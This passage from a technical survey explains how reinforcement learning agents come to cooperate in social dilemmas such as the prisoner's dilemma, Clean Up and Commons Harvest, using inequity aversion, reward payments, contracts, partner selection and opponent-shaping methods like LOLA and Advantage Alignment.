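Rewarding each agent with the average of both players' points makes cooperation the dominant strategy. Cooperating yields a reward of 40 instead of 31 against a cooperator, and 31 instead of 25 against a defector. Giving the partner's points just over a third of the weight is enough to make cooperation dominant. But an agent with the shared reward also keeps cooperating with a selfish partner, so the partner gets 50 points a round and the agent gets 12. An inequity-averse agent would defect in return, and both would get 25.

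Changing the rewards arguably replaces the dilemma with an easier game. Hughes and colleagues make this objection to group rewards, which they think assume away the question of how altruism emerges in individuals, but they also chose their own agents' preferences. Someone who controls all the agents may not mind, since two cooperating agents earn 40 points each instead of 25 under the original game's rewards. If the agents have different owners, however, each owner can gain by sending a selfish agent into a group of unconditional cooperators.

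### Guilt and envy in simulated worlds

In a simulated world, players eat apples at different moments, so comparing only their latest rewards would make whoever has just eaten look rich. Hughes and colleagues instead compared running totals that fade over time:

eₜ = δλ × eₜ₋₁ + rₜ.

Here rₜ is the latest reward, δ is the discount factor and λ controls how quickly old rewards fade. Every agent could see every other agent's total.

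The researchers got their best results with α = 5 and β = 0.05. Although β is small, the penalty recurs at every step. If totals fade by 2.5% a step, a rate that later researchers used, one apple adds 1 + 0.975 + 0.975² + … = 40 points to its eater's totals over time. If the other agents have eaten nothing, guilt subtracts 0.05 × 40 = 2 points from the eater's reward, while the apple adds only 1.

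Hughes and colleagues tested these preferences in Clean Up and in a version of Commons Harvest. In both games, an agent could spend 1 point to fine another agent 50.

Guilt, but not envy, helped agents cooperate in Clean Up. A guilty agent that is ahead can reduce its penalty by cleaning the river, because cleaning produces apples for the others to eat. But guilt helped only when a large part of the group had it, and Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that selfish agents can exploit guilty ones.

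In Commons Harvest, guilt helped only a little, but one envious agent among five was enough to make the harvest sustainable. It fined agents that took too many apples, and they learned to hold back. With the same rate of fading, an apple eaten by one of the other four lowers an envious agent's reward by up to 5/4 × 40 = 50 points, so it gains by giving up 1 point to impose a fine that removes the other agent's lead. The group preserved its apple supply but lost much of the apples' value to fines, as people do when they first start punishing free riders.

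These benefits disappeared when the researchers delayed the penalties. Inequity aversion therefore helps partly because it gives agents immediate feedback about harm that would otherwise appear much later.

Envy can also lead agents to harm others without gaining anything themselves. In another test, two agents had separate rooms, one with twice as many apples as the other. Envious agents in the poorer room pressed a button that removed their neighbour's apples.

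### Groups with mixed preferences

Hughes and colleagues varied how many agents in a group were inequity-averse. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020) studied diversity more systematically in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*. They used social value orientation, a concept from psychology that describes how a person would like to divide rewards between themselves and others. *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2023) explains that competitive people maximise their lead over others, prosocial people maximise the total, and altruistic people maximise what others get.

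McKee and colleagues express a division of rewards as an angle:

θ = arctan(average reward of the others / own reward).

The angle is 45° if a player earns as much as the others do on average. In the prisoner's dilemma above, it is about 13° for a player who exploits a cooperator and 77° for the cooperator. Each agent has a target angle and loses reward in proportion to its distance from that target:

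U = r − w × |target − θ|.

The researchers trained populations of 30 agents, drawing five at a time to play Clean Up or a harvesting game where apples grew in separate patches. For each game, they trained 12 populations whose members all had the same target and 80 whose members had different targets. The table gives the average total points per group and the equality score introduced earlier, which is 1 if all agents earn the same.

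| Target angles | Harvest, points | Harvest, equality | Clean Up, points | Clean Up, equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 0° (selfish) | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| All 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| All 90° (altruistic) | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
| Mixed, average 45° | 764 | 0.95 | 6 | 0.38 |
| Mixed, average 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |

Populations of pure altruists earned a high total reward but shared it very unequally. Every agent preferred the others to have the apples, but some agents still had to eat them, so a few specialised in eating while most worked for the rest.

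Mixed populations with an average target of 75° earned more than three times as much in Clean Up as the altruists, and shared it far more equally. McKee and colleagues attribute this to diversity, but they trained no population in which every agent had a target of 75°, so the advantage may instead come from the less extreme average. At 45°, where a direct comparison is possible, diversity made little difference. Among the mixed populations with a high average target, greater diversity was associated with a somewhat higher median reward in the harvesting game, but McKee and colleagues found no significant effect of this kind in Clean Up.

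### Can such preferences evolve?

In *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2018) let the agents' preferences evolve instead of choosing them. Each agent learned by reinforcement as usual, but a small neural network added an intrinsic reward based on all five players' recent rewards. The more successful networks spread through a population of 50 agents, with small random changes.

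Without these networks, groups earned about 0 points in Clean Up and 400 in Commons Harvest. Results with the networks depended on how the researchers selected them and formed the groups.

| Reward network | Selected for | Groups | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One per agent | The agent's own score | Random | No improvement in Clean Up, moderate improvement in Commons Harvest |
| One per agent | The agent's own score | Cooperative agents play together | High scores in both games |
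| Same for all five players | The group's total score | Random | High scores in both games |

In random groups, an agent that cleans helps its selfish co-players as much as anyone else, so selection by individual score favours selfish networks. Grouping cooperative agents together lets them benefit from one another's help, but grouping didn't work without the reward networks. Agents needed both cooperative partners and a reward that reflected how others were doing.

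Evolution can find useful preferences, but the researchers still had to decide who played with whom or whose success counted. Competing developers might not agree to use one reward network and judge it by everyone's results. The agents also knew one another's rewards exactly, which Wang and colleagues acknowledge is unusual in real systems.

### Combining altruism with fairness

Altruism can leave a few agents with most of the apples, while a dislike of inequality alone leaves mutual defection stable. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* combines the two in one formula:

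U = (a × own^ρ + (1 − a) × other^ρ)^(1/ρ).

The weight a measures selfishness. At ρ = 1 the formula is a weighted average, and lower values of ρ make unequal outcomes less attractive. Agents apply the formula to expected future rewards, not past ones. For Clean Up, the researchers chose a = 0.3 and ρ = 0.2 after trying various values. In the prisoner's dilemma above, these settings would make exploiting a cooperator worth 19 points and cooperating with a defector worth 34. Mutual cooperation would still be worth 40 and mutual defection 25, so an agent would do better by cooperating whatever the other player did.

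The researchers trained pairs of agents in normal Clean Up and in a harder version where the cleaning beam failed half the time, with ten runs of each method. They also trained pairs in Commons Harvest.

| Reward | Runs in which both clean, normal | Runs in which both clean, hard | Points per game, hard Clean Up | Points per game, Commons Harvest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altruism and fairness | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 310 | 720 |
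| Inequity aversion | 3 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 140 | 430 |
| Average of both agents | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 180 | 580 |
| Own points only | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 120 | 490 |

When two agents shared a reward, one always left all the cleaning to the other, although both would have gained from more cleaning. A shared reward also makes it harder for an agent to learn which of its own actions helped, because it receives points for its partner's actions too. Hughes and colleagues had warned that this problem gets worse in larger groups.

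The Clean Up result is strong for pairs. However, the Commons Harvest comparison used only one random seed, and the rival methods date from 2018 or earlier. The researchers also didn't test their agents against selfish ones. An agent that weights its partner's points more than twice as heavily as its own would probably be easy to exploit, especially since these agents tended not to punish free riders.

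### Learning to pay others

Selfish agents may also cooperate if others reward them for it. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a defector gains 25 points when its partner switches from defection to cooperation. The partner loses only 13 points by switching, so both are better off if the defector gives the partner between 13 and 25 points to switch.

The simplest way to let agents reward each other is to give them an extra action that sends reward to another agent. But sending reward changes the recipient's behaviour only after the recipient has learned from it, often many games later. An ordinary learner is trained only on the rewards within one game, so it accounts for the reward it loses by sending but not for the later benefit.

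Yang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents*, gave each agent a separate neural network that decides how much to pay the others for their actions. Training repeats three steps:

1. The agents play a game, and each one updates its policy using its own points plus any payments it received.
2. They play again with the updated policies.
3. Each agent adjusts its payments to increase its own points in the second game, minus a cost for the payments it made in the first.

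To make this adjustment, an agent multiplies the effect of its payments on the recipient's policy by the effect of that policy on the agent's own points. The agent therefore has to know or estimate how the recipient learns.

Yang and colleagues proved that two such agents learn to cooperate in a simple version of the prisoner's dilemma, and confirmed it in simulations where the agents remembered one round. They also tested the method in Escape Room, where one agent must pull a lever, losing 1 point, so that another can leave through a door and earn 10. Pairs came close to the best possible total of 9 points, while ordinary learners had negative totals. Agents with a simple action for giving rewards to others sometimes succeeded, but their results varied widely across the 20 runs.

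In Clean Up with two agents, one learned to clean while the other ate nearly all the apples and rewarded the cleaner. Their combined reward came close to that of a single program controlling both agents. This version was easier than the usual one because the map was small and both agents could see all of it.

When one agent rewards another, the recipient adds the amount to its own reward, but the giver counts it as a loss only when adjusting what it gives, not when learning how to act, so the reward is not a true transfer. Recipients also can't refuse these rewards. When Yang and colleagues paired one of their agents with an ordinary learner in the prisoner's dilemma, their agent rewarded the other for cooperating and defected itself. They leave open how to prevent agents from using such rewards to exploit others.

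### When the payoffs change

The incentive needed to make cooperation worthwhile depends on the size of the game's payoffs. Yang and colleagues capped incentives at 3 points in their prisoner's dilemma, where a player gives up 1 point by cooperating. If all payoffs were ten times as large, a cooperating player would give up 10 points and no allowed incentive could make up for the loss, although the dilemma would be the same.

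In *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026) point out that rewards may change because of shifting demand or faulty sensors. In their tests, learned payments produced cooperation in the original prisoner's dilemma but not after the researchers rescaled its payoffs. Inequity aversion failed in both cases. Another method, in which agents exchange tokens of a fixed value, needs tokens worth at least the larger of P − S and (T − R)/3, which is 13 points in the game above. This minimum changes whenever the payoffs do.

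Their own method, DRIVE, calculates the payment from the rewards themselves. An agent that does at least as well as it expected sends its latest reward to its neighbours. Each neighbour subtracts that reward from its own recent average and sends back the difference. The first agent adds the lowest difference it receives to its reward, and each neighbour subtracts the lowest difference it has calculated from its own reward.

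Suppose a defector earns 50 points from a partner who has been averaging 12. After this disappointing round, the partner sends no message of its own, but it replies to the defector with 12 − 50 = −38. The defector's reward falls to 12 and the cooperator's rises from 12 to 50, so their payoffs swap. Cooperation is now dominant, because cooperating with a cooperator pays more than the 12 from defecting, and cooperating with a defector pays 50, more than mutual defection. The same is true in any prisoner's dilemma, because the reward for mutual cooperation (R) is always greater than the original payoff for cooperating with a defector (S), and the original payoff for defecting against a cooperator (T) is always greater than the payoff for mutual defection (P).

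More generally, the defector ends up with its partner's recent average. So if both have cooperated for a long time, the first defection earns 40 points, no more than cooperating would. Further defections earn less as the partner's average falls.

Altmann and colleagues prove that their method makes cooperation the better choice, but not that learners will discover this. They also report that the method maintained cooperation in more complex games with changing rewards, where rival methods failed. It relies on agents reporting their rewards honestly and accepting the adjustments. A selfish newcomer that reported nothing would receive no replies and keep its 50 points.

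### Contracts that agents can reject

A binding contract can solve this problem. In *Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022), one agent can propose a contract before the game starts that specifies how much reward the agents must transfer to one another in different situations. If any agent rejects it, they play the original game.

For example, a contract might require anyone who defects against a cooperator to give the cooperator 19 points. In the game above, defecting against a cooperator would then earn 31 points instead of 50, and cooperating with a defector would earn 31 instead of 12. Any transfer above 13 points makes cooperating the better choice whatever the other agent does. Both agents should accept the contract, because they can expect 40 points each with it and only 25 without it.

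Unconditional gifts can't do this because giving reward away after the partner has moved only lowers the giver's own reward. A selfish agent therefore has no reason to keep an informal promise to give some away.

Contracts could also require particular actions, but as *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (2023) points out, someone would have to specify what each agent must do in every possible situation. Transfers leave agents free to choose their actions. In Clean Up, for example, one agent can offer another some of its reward for each square of river the other cleans.

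Christoffersen and colleagues prove that if agents can propose a wide enough range of contracts, every subgame-perfect equilibrium maximizes the group's total reward. In a subgame-perfect equilibrium, each agent's strategy is a best reply to the others' strategies from every point in the game onwards, so no agent relies on empty threats.

The proof assumes that everyone can see the full state of the game and that the contract can identify who broke from the plan. The contract's terms also take effect automatically, so nobody can refuse to pay. A selfish newcomer therefore can't profit by breaking a contract, but it can veto one, which returns the group to the original dilemma.

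The proposer can also keep the entire gain. In the game above, it could demand a signing fee of 15 points. The other agent would then end up with 25 points, the same as without a contract. The proposer would end up with 55, more than it could earn by exploiting a cooperator.

Christoffersen and colleagues tested contracts with two, four and eight agents. Training lasted 1 million steps in the prisoner's dilemma and a public goods game, and 10 million in Clean Up, Commons Harvest and a traffic game. Standard learning algorithms came close to the best outcome in several games. In Clean Up and Commons Harvest, agents trained with a method designed for contracts did about as well as a single program controlling all of them, or better. They could do better because the single program also had to learn within a fixed number of steps.

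### Submitting to a sovereign

The philosopher Thomas Hobbes argued that promises are worthless without a power to enforce them. In *Escaping the State of Nature*, a Harvard undergraduate thesis, Long (2019) tried to give Q-learning agents such a power.

In Long's game, four agents take turns on a four-by-four board and earn points for the territory they hold. An agent gains 10 points by invading another's territory, and the victim loses 25. After each round, the agents vote on whether to submit to a sovereign. If a majority agrees, all four must stay on their own land for the next round, and they receive a bonus. If the vote fails, those who voted for the sovereign lose 10 points. The agents learn from one another's experiences as well as their own.

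In three runs of 250,000 steps, invasions fell to zero and scores rose quickly. Ordinary Q-learners kept invading one another, and their scores improved slowly and irregularly.

The sovereign is a fixed rule of the game, not an agent that learns how to govern. Nobody can invade after a successful vote, so peace is automatic and the agents have learned only to vote for it. The bonus comes from outside the group, whereas people in punishment experiments pay to punish. Long tested the vote, the bonus and the shared learning only together, so we can't tell which mattered most. In about two thirds of 15 further tests, the game had the payoffs of a stag hunt, which is easier to solve than a prisoner's dilemma because nobody gains by exploiting a cooperator.

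### Choosing a partner

Agents can also learn to cooperate without payments or added preferences if they can choose whom to play with. In *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems*, Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi (2019) tested this with selfish Q-learners in a prisoner's dilemma with T = 4, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. In every round, each agent sees what all the others did in their last game and picks one of them to play with, and the chosen agent can't refuse.

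No payoff is negative, so an agent that others choose more often has more chances to earn points. An agent that cooperates earns about a point less in the current game but can attract partners for later ones.

Across 14 runs, the populations went through four phases:

1. At first, agents chose partners almost at random and learned to defect.
2. After about 2,500 training episodes, they had learned to pick partners who had just cooperated, and mostly exploited them.
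3. From about 5,000 episodes, agents began to defect against partners who had defected in their last game, so exploitation paid less.
4. By about 15,000 episodes, most agents played a form of tit-for-tat, and mutual cooperation was the most common outcome.

When the researchers paired agents at random instead, the agents quickly learned to defect and kept defecting. With more exploration, the population passed through the phases faster but cooperated less in the end. With too little, cooperation did not become established.

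This result depends on each agent having an accurate record of every other agent's last move. The agents also had little opportunity to abuse that record, because they could base their move only on the partner's last action. This left four possible strategies: always cooperate, always defect, tit-for-tat and its opposite. An agent that also considered its own record could cooperate once to look trustworthy, exploit the next partner it attracted, and then cooperate again to repair its reputation. A longer public record would make this pattern easier to detect.

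## Agents that take account of how others learn

Opponent shaping changes how an agent learns but, unlike payments, contracts and partner choice, does not change the game or its rewards. An independent learner adjusts its policy to earn more against its partner's current behaviour. An agent that uses opponent shaping also considers how its policy will affect what the partner learns next. It is still selfish, because it takes the partner's learning into account only to earn more points for itself.

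Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, introduced the idea with a method they named LOLA.

### One step of foresight

Let V₁ be the agent's expected return and V₂ its partner's. Both depend on the two players' policies, which have parameters θ₁ and θ₂. An ordinary learner moves θ₁ in the direction that raises V₁(θ₁, θ₂). A LOLA agent tries to raise V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂) instead, where Δθ₂ is the step that the partner is about to take. It assumes that the partner is an ordinary learner with learning rate η, so that Δθ₂ = η × ∂V₂/∂θ₂. The resulting update is

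change in θ₁ = α × ∂V₁/∂θ₁ + α × η × (∂V₁/∂θ₂) × (∂²V₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂).

The term before the plus sign is the ordinary policy gradient. The term after it multiplies two effects: how much the agent gains when the partner's policy changes, and how much the agent's own policy alters the direction in which the partner learns.

The donation game with b = 3, c = 1 and δ = 0.9 shows why this rewards reciprocity. Two learners that start at random both drift towards defection there, because neither responds to the other. Let p and q again be an agent's probabilities of cooperating after its partner cooperates and after its partner defects. One more cooperative move then changes the partner's return by

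δ·b·(p − q) − c = 2.7 × (p − q) − 1.

At the random start this is −1. If the agent raises p to 0.6 and lowers q to 0.4, it becomes −0.46, which roughly halves the partner's incentive to defect. The agent earns 3 points each time the partner cooperates, so the added term in its update pushes p up and q down. The ordinary gradient also pushes q down, but it pushes p down too. If the added term is large enough to outweigh this effect on p, the agent moves towards tit-for-tat.

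Foerster and colleagues tested this in the prisoner's dilemma, counting each year in prison as −1 point, so each agent scored −1 for mutual cooperation and −2 for mutual defection. The agents remembered one round and knew the exact gradients. With the discount factor of 0.96 used in the test, the basin of attraction of always-defect is only about 0.04.

| Pair | First learner's payoff per round | Second learner's payoff per round |
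|---|---|---|
| Two ordinary learners | −1.99 | −1.99 |
| LOLA and an ordinary learner | −1.28 | −1.54 |
| Two LOLA agents | −1.04 | −1.04 |

An agent does better using LOLA than ordinary learning, whichever kind of partner it has. Pairs of LOLA agents played tit-for-tat 81% of the time, compared with 21% for ordinary learners. According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), this surprised the researchers, who had not built tit-for-tat into the method. Pairs of LOLA agents still averaged −1.17 when they had to estimate the gradients from play.

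Foerster and colleagues tested whether an agent that assumes its partner uses LOLA could shape a LOLA agent, as LOLA can shape an ordinary learner. It earned −1.17 against a LOLA agent, less than the −1.04 it would have earned by using LOLA itself. They left open whether an opponent that searches more widely for weaknesses could exploit LOLA.

### What LOLA has to assume

LOLA requires the partner's payoffs, learning rule and policy parameters. An agent can try to infer the policy from the partner's moves, but this works less well. In Coins, where taking a coin of the partner's colour makes the partner lose 2 points, LOLA agents with access to each other's parameters took coins of their own colour about 80% of the time. Agents that had to infer the policy did so about 60% of the time, and ordinary learners took coins regardless of colour. Each coin adds an average of 0.6 points to the pair's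 combined score at 80%, but only 0.2 at 60%.

The assumption about the learning rule is also false whenever both agents use LOLA, because each expects the other to take an ordinary learning step when it actually takes a LOLA step. *COLA* (2022) calls this inconsistent and notes that LOLA agents behave as if they could shape their partner without having to adapt to being shaped. *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (2018) similarly attributes LOLA's failures to agents acting on the expectation that their partner will comply. Two LOLA agents can even move away from a stable solution they had already reached. Assuming that the partner uses LOLA doesn't remove the inconsistency, because the partner may make the same assumption, in which case it is no longer using plain LOLA.

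Computation is also a problem because the factor ∂²V₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂ has an entry for every pair of parameters, one from each player. Two memory-one players with five parameters each need 25 entries, while two small networks with 10,000 parameters each would need 100 million. A program can avoid writing out every entry, but it still has to estimate the effect from sampled games. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) lists the high variance of such estimates among LOLA's main limitations, along with its focus on the partner's immediate response.

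Several later methods each fix one of these faults. According to *LOQA* (2024), COLA drops the assumption that the partner is an ordinary learner, and stable opponent shaping mixes LOLA with a safer rule that has convergence guarantees. *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022) addresses LOLA's sensitivity to how a policy is parameterized.

### Advantage Alignment

Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, assume only that the partner tries to maximise its own return and chooses an action with a probability proportional to e^(β·Q), where Q is the action's value to the partner. An agent can then influence its partner by changing the value of the partner's actions, without simulating a learning step.

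The method changes one quantity in the ordinary policy gradient, the advantage. This is how much better a move turned out than the agent's average from the same state, and the agent makes moves with a positive advantage more likely. Write A₁ for the agent's advantage and A₂ for its partner's. At time t, Advantage Alignment replaces A₁(t) with

A₁(t) + β × δ × [ sum over earlier rounds k of δ^(t−k) × A₁(k) ] × A₂(t).

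If the agent has recently done better than expected, the sum in brackets is positive and the added term favours moves that help the partner. If it has done worse, the sum is negative and the term favours moves that hurt the partner.

The added term can be calculated exactly for the random start in the donation game. An agent earns 1 point per round on average. It gets 2 or 3 points if its partner cooperates, on average 1.5 more than usual, and −1 or 0 if its partner defects, on average 1.5 less. Earlier rounds cancel out on average, so the sum in brackets is 0.9 × 1.5 = 1.35 after the partner has cooperated and −1.35 after it has defected. Cooperating in the current round has an advantage of −0.5 for the agent and 1.5 for its partner, and defecting reverses both signs. With β = 1, the size of the added term is 0.9 × 1.35 × 1.5 = 1.82.

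| Partner's last move | Modified advantage of cooperating | Modified advantage of defecting |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated | −0.5 + 1.82 = 1.32 | 0.5 − 1.82 = −1.32 |
| Defected | −0.5 − 1.82 = −2.32 | 0.5 + 1.82 = 2.32 |

So the agent learns to cooperate after cooperation and defect after defection, as a LOLA agent does. With these payoffs, this happens only if β is above about 0.27. Duque and colleagues prove that, under a technical condition on the policies, LOLA's added term also consists of products of the two players' advantages.

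The method avoids second derivatives, but it still needs the partner's rewards to estimate A₂. Duque and colleagues prove that the added term is zero at any Nash equilibrium. The term therefore does not push agents away from a cooperative equilibrium, but it also cannot move them out of permanent mutual defection.

In the experiments, agents with a memory of the whole game learned something close to tit-for-tat in a 16-round prisoner's dilemma. In a negotiation game, ordinary PPO agents claimed as much as they could of every item. Agents trained on the sum of both players' rewards cooperated with each other, but PPO agents exploited them. Advantage Alignment agents cooperated with each other and did reasonably well against an opponent that always claimed everything.

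Duque and colleagues also tried a seven-player version of Commons Harvest, in which five copies of an agent share the apples with two over-harvesters. On a scale where a random agent scores 0 and a selfish agent trained for a long time scores 1, their best agent averaged 1.63, and no other method they compared exceeded 0.94. They selected that agent from ten training runs, so the score doesn't measure how reliably the method works.

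With more than two players, reciprocity becomes less precise. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) gives a version of the formula in which the agent multiplies its own past advantages by the sum of all the other players' current advantages. An agent that has done badly therefore becomes less inclined to help anyone, just as a player who withholds tokens in a public goods game hurts free riders and contributors alike.

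### How extortion can lead to cooperation

LOLA earned more than the ordinary learner it was paired with (−1.28 against −1.54), although both did better than they would have under mutual defection. Agents that look further ahead can take a larger share of the reward. In model-free opponent shaping (M-FOS), which Lu and colleagues introduced in 2022, an agent treats a series of games as one long game and learns to change its policy between games so that its partner's learning benefits it over the series. These agents discovered extortion, a type of strategy that the physicists William Press and Freeman Dyson had described in 2012.

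An extortioner makes cooperation worthwhile for its partner but keeps most of the gain. In the donation game, an extortioner might cooperate half the time after its partner cooperates, and never after its partner defects. A partner that always cooperates then earns 3 × 0.5 − 1 = 0.5 points a round, and the extortioner earns 3 − 0.5 = 2.5. A partner that always defects earns nothing after the opening round. An ordinary learner facing this strategy gains 2.7 × 0.5 − 1 = 0.35 points from each extra cooperative move, so it learns to cooperate even though the extortioner earns much more.

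Meulemans and colleagues argue that extortion also explains how selfish agents come to cooperate. They call an agent learning-aware if it can observe its partners over many games and so see them learn, and naive if it treats each game separately. Their account, which they tested in the prisoner's dilemma with exact gradients, has three steps:

1. A learning-aware agent learns to extort a naive one, even if it starts out always defecting.
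2. Two extortioners that then train against each other become cooperative.
3. Cooperation emerges in a group that contains both kinds of agent, but a group of only learning-aware agents stays in mutual defection.

The example above helps explain the second step. Each extortioner now faces a partner whose p − q is 0.5, above the 0.37 at which cooperating becomes worthwhile, so each does better by cooperating more. Neither can extort the other in the usual way, because neither updates its policy during the series.

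Naive learners give learning-aware agents a reason to abandon mutual defection. An agent that always defects can gain by learning to extort naive learners, so mutual defection is no longer an equilibrium for the group. Without naive learners, no agent observes another one learning, and an agent has no experience connecting its own defection with its partners' later behaviour.

Meulemans and colleagues explain LOLA in the same way. A LOLA agent simulates a naive learner that starts from the policy of the agent's actual partner. After one simulated step, this learner still plays much like the partner, so the agent is in effect both shaping a naive learner and responding to another extortioner. After many steps, the learner no longer resembles the partner, and only the incentive to extort remains. As this account predicts, LOLA agents that looked a few steps ahead cooperated, while those that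 looked many steps ahead did badly. When the researchers froze the policy of an agent that looked 20 steps ahead and trained a new naive learner against it, the learner ended up cooperating on unfair terms. The far-sighted pairs had therefore failed because each agent tried to extort the other, not because they had learned to defect unconditionally.

To apply the idea without access to partners' parameters, the researchers derived a policy gradient for agents that remember a long series of games. The main difficulty is that a naive learner updates its policy after a batch of parallel games. With a batch of 100, a single move has a hundredth of its usual influence on the update, but the update affects all 100 games that follow. A method that counted later rewards in only one of the parallel series would miss 99% of the effect, so the new method adds up the later rewards from all of them.

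Agents trained this way extorted naive learners and cooperated with one another, without being told which kind of partner they had. When the same networks learned with the M-FOS rule, the whole group ended up defecting. In a two-player version of Clean Up, learning-aware agents got naive partners to do more of the cleaning, but the naive partners still earned more than they did with agents trained by other methods.

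### Varied partners instead of a model of learning

Meulemans and colleagues describe naive agents as fast learners and learning-aware agents as slow ones. Weis and colleagues tested whether a single agent could be both. An agent that remembers the whole game can work out its partner's strategy in the early rounds and adapt later in the same game, without any change to its network. It therefore learns quickly within each game, which makes it vulnerable to extortion. Training changes its network slowly, over many games, and can teach it to extort others.

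Agents played half of their 100-round games against random memory-one strategies and half against another learner, which gave them a reason to adapt within a game. In one of the two learning methods the researchers used, each agent learned independently through ordinary actor–critic learning. The other method trained a network to predict the course of the game and chose moves by simulating the next 15 rounds.

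With both methods, learners cooperated with each other, but they defected against each other when trained without the random strategies. They also defected when the researchers kept the random strategies but told each agent at the start of a game whether its partner was a learner and, if not, which strategy it was playing. An agent with this information doesn't need to test its partner. It can learn separate responses to fixed strategies and to other learners, so its games against learners are much like those of a pair that trains alone.

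Weis and colleagues also tested the steps separately. They first trained an agent only against random strategies, and it learned to find good replies within a game. They then froze this agent and trained a new one against it, and the new agent learned to extort it. With the actor–critic method, the extortioner scored about 1.25 points a round in a game where mutual cooperation gives 1. Finally, they let two extortioners train against each other. The prediction-based agents came to cooperate. The actor–critic agents did so at first, but in some runs later went back to defecting, which the researchers attribute to unstable training.

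The fixed length of the games is another reason for caution. If the agents could count to 100 rounds, backward induction would give them a reason to defect. Weis and colleagues chose that length because it is practically endless for their small networks. A larger network might learn to defect near the end, as experienced people do in games with a known last round.

### Does independent learning have to fail?

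Foerster and colleagues argued that ordinary learners fail to cooperate because they treat the other agent as a static part of the environment. The actor–critic agents in the study by Weis and colleagues also treat the other agent this way but still learn to cooperate, so independent learning does not have to end in defection. Two policy gradient learners with short memories usually fail to cooperate when they are randomly initialized and play only each other. Changing their memory and their partners can be enough to produce cooperation without changing the learning rule.

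Other results in favour of independent learning support the same conclusion. Q-learners cooperate in the most favourable versions of the prisoner's dilemma, and Wolfe and Plotkin's large populations cooperate when their members learn at different speeds. In these populations, as in the games with random strategies, some partners keep responding to cooperation while the learner is still changing, so the learner has time to discover that cooperating brings higher rewards.

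A designer still has to arrange this, for example by keeping the random strategies in the training pool. The result might be different if only one of two companies trained its agents this way, which Weis and colleagues did not test. They also tuned the learning settings for each experiment.

People in the laboratory are in a somewhat similar position to these agents. They meet a series of strangers who play different strategies, don't know which strategy each stranger is playing, and can remember the whole supergame. This may partly explain why they often cooperate without any special learning rule.

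### Seeing the game from the partner's side

LOLA and Advantage Alignment need the partner's rewards. Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*, replace them with the agent's estimate of what it would earn in the partner's place. The agent learns to predict how its partner will respond to each of its possible moves, and values a move as

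Q(own move, partner's move) + w × Q(partner's predicted response, own move),

where w is a weight that the designer chooses. In the second Q the roles are reversed. Take a prisoner's dilemma with T = 4, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, set w to 1 and ignore later rounds. If the agent expects its partner to cooperate, cooperating is worth 3 + 3 = 6 and defecting 4 + 0 = 4. If it expects defection, cooperating is worth 0 + 4 = 4 and defecting 1 + 1 = 2. It cooperates in both cases, just like an agent that receives both players' points.

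The purely cooperative agent is also just as easy to exploit. Against a PPO learner, it earned 0.7 points a round while the learner earned 3.7. Morri and colleagues therefore trained a second policy, with a minus sign in place of the plus, that tries to hurt the partner. The agent starts with the cooperative policy and keeps a running total of how much it has lost because the partner did not cooperate. When the total passes a threshold, the agent uses the hostile policy for a fixed number of rounds, then resets the total and returns to cooperation. Lerer and Peysakhovich had used a similar rule, but their agent needed policies trained in advance.

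The table gives the two players' combined payoff per round. In the traveller's dilemma, each player names a number from 2 to 10. Both receive the lower number, but the player who named it gets 2 extra and the other loses 2. The switching agent learned both its policies while it played.

| Game | Two PPO learners | PPO learner and switching agent | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 2 | 5.99 | 6 |
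| Stag hunt | 4 | 7.98 | 8 |
| Traveller's dilemma | 14 | 16.8 | 20 |

A single reciprocating agent can thus teach an ordinary learner to cooperate without modelling how the learner updates. The PPO learner needed only a partner that reliably made defection unprofitable. However, the agent's reciprocity comes from its switching rule, whereas LOLA agents learned to reciprocate.

Reversing the roles works only if both players have the same possible moves and the game has the same structure for each. The size of the payoffs can differ, and pairs of the cooperative agents still reached the best outcome when the difference was large. The method handles only two players. An agent would also have to estimate its partner's policy, because the formula for updating the cooperative policy averages over it, although Morri and colleagues write that agents need no access to that policy.

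Punishment helped less in the two-player version of Clean Up. Two PPO learners had a combined score of 14, compared with 18 for a PPO learner and the purely cooperative agent, and 16 for a PPO learner and the switching agent. These scores varied too much between runs to rank the pairs clearly. A frozen partner can't clean, and the switching agent tried to freeze its partner with a beam about five times as often as cooperative agents tried to freeze each other.

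### A tournament and some failed reproductions

Researchers usually compare a new shaping method with their own implementations of its rivals. In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) first tried to reproduce each method's published results with its original settings. They could not do so for Advantage Alignment or LOQA, the method it builds on, and left both out of their tournament. Reciprocator worked with its released code but not with the formula in the paper. They did reproduce the M-FOS results, and the method did better in Coins than originally reported. The failed reproduction is a reason not to rely too heavily on the scores for Advantage Alignment, though it doesn't prove that the original results were wrong.

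In the tournament, each pair played 50 matches of 20 rounds and learned between matches. In the prisoner's dilemma, LOLA agents that had to infer their partner's policy had the second-highest average score against other methods. Paired with their own copies, they closed about 43% of the gap between the worst and the best method, compared with 3% for ordinary learners. LOLA therefore keeps its advantage without access to the partner's parameters, but 50 updates are too few for it to reach full cooperation.

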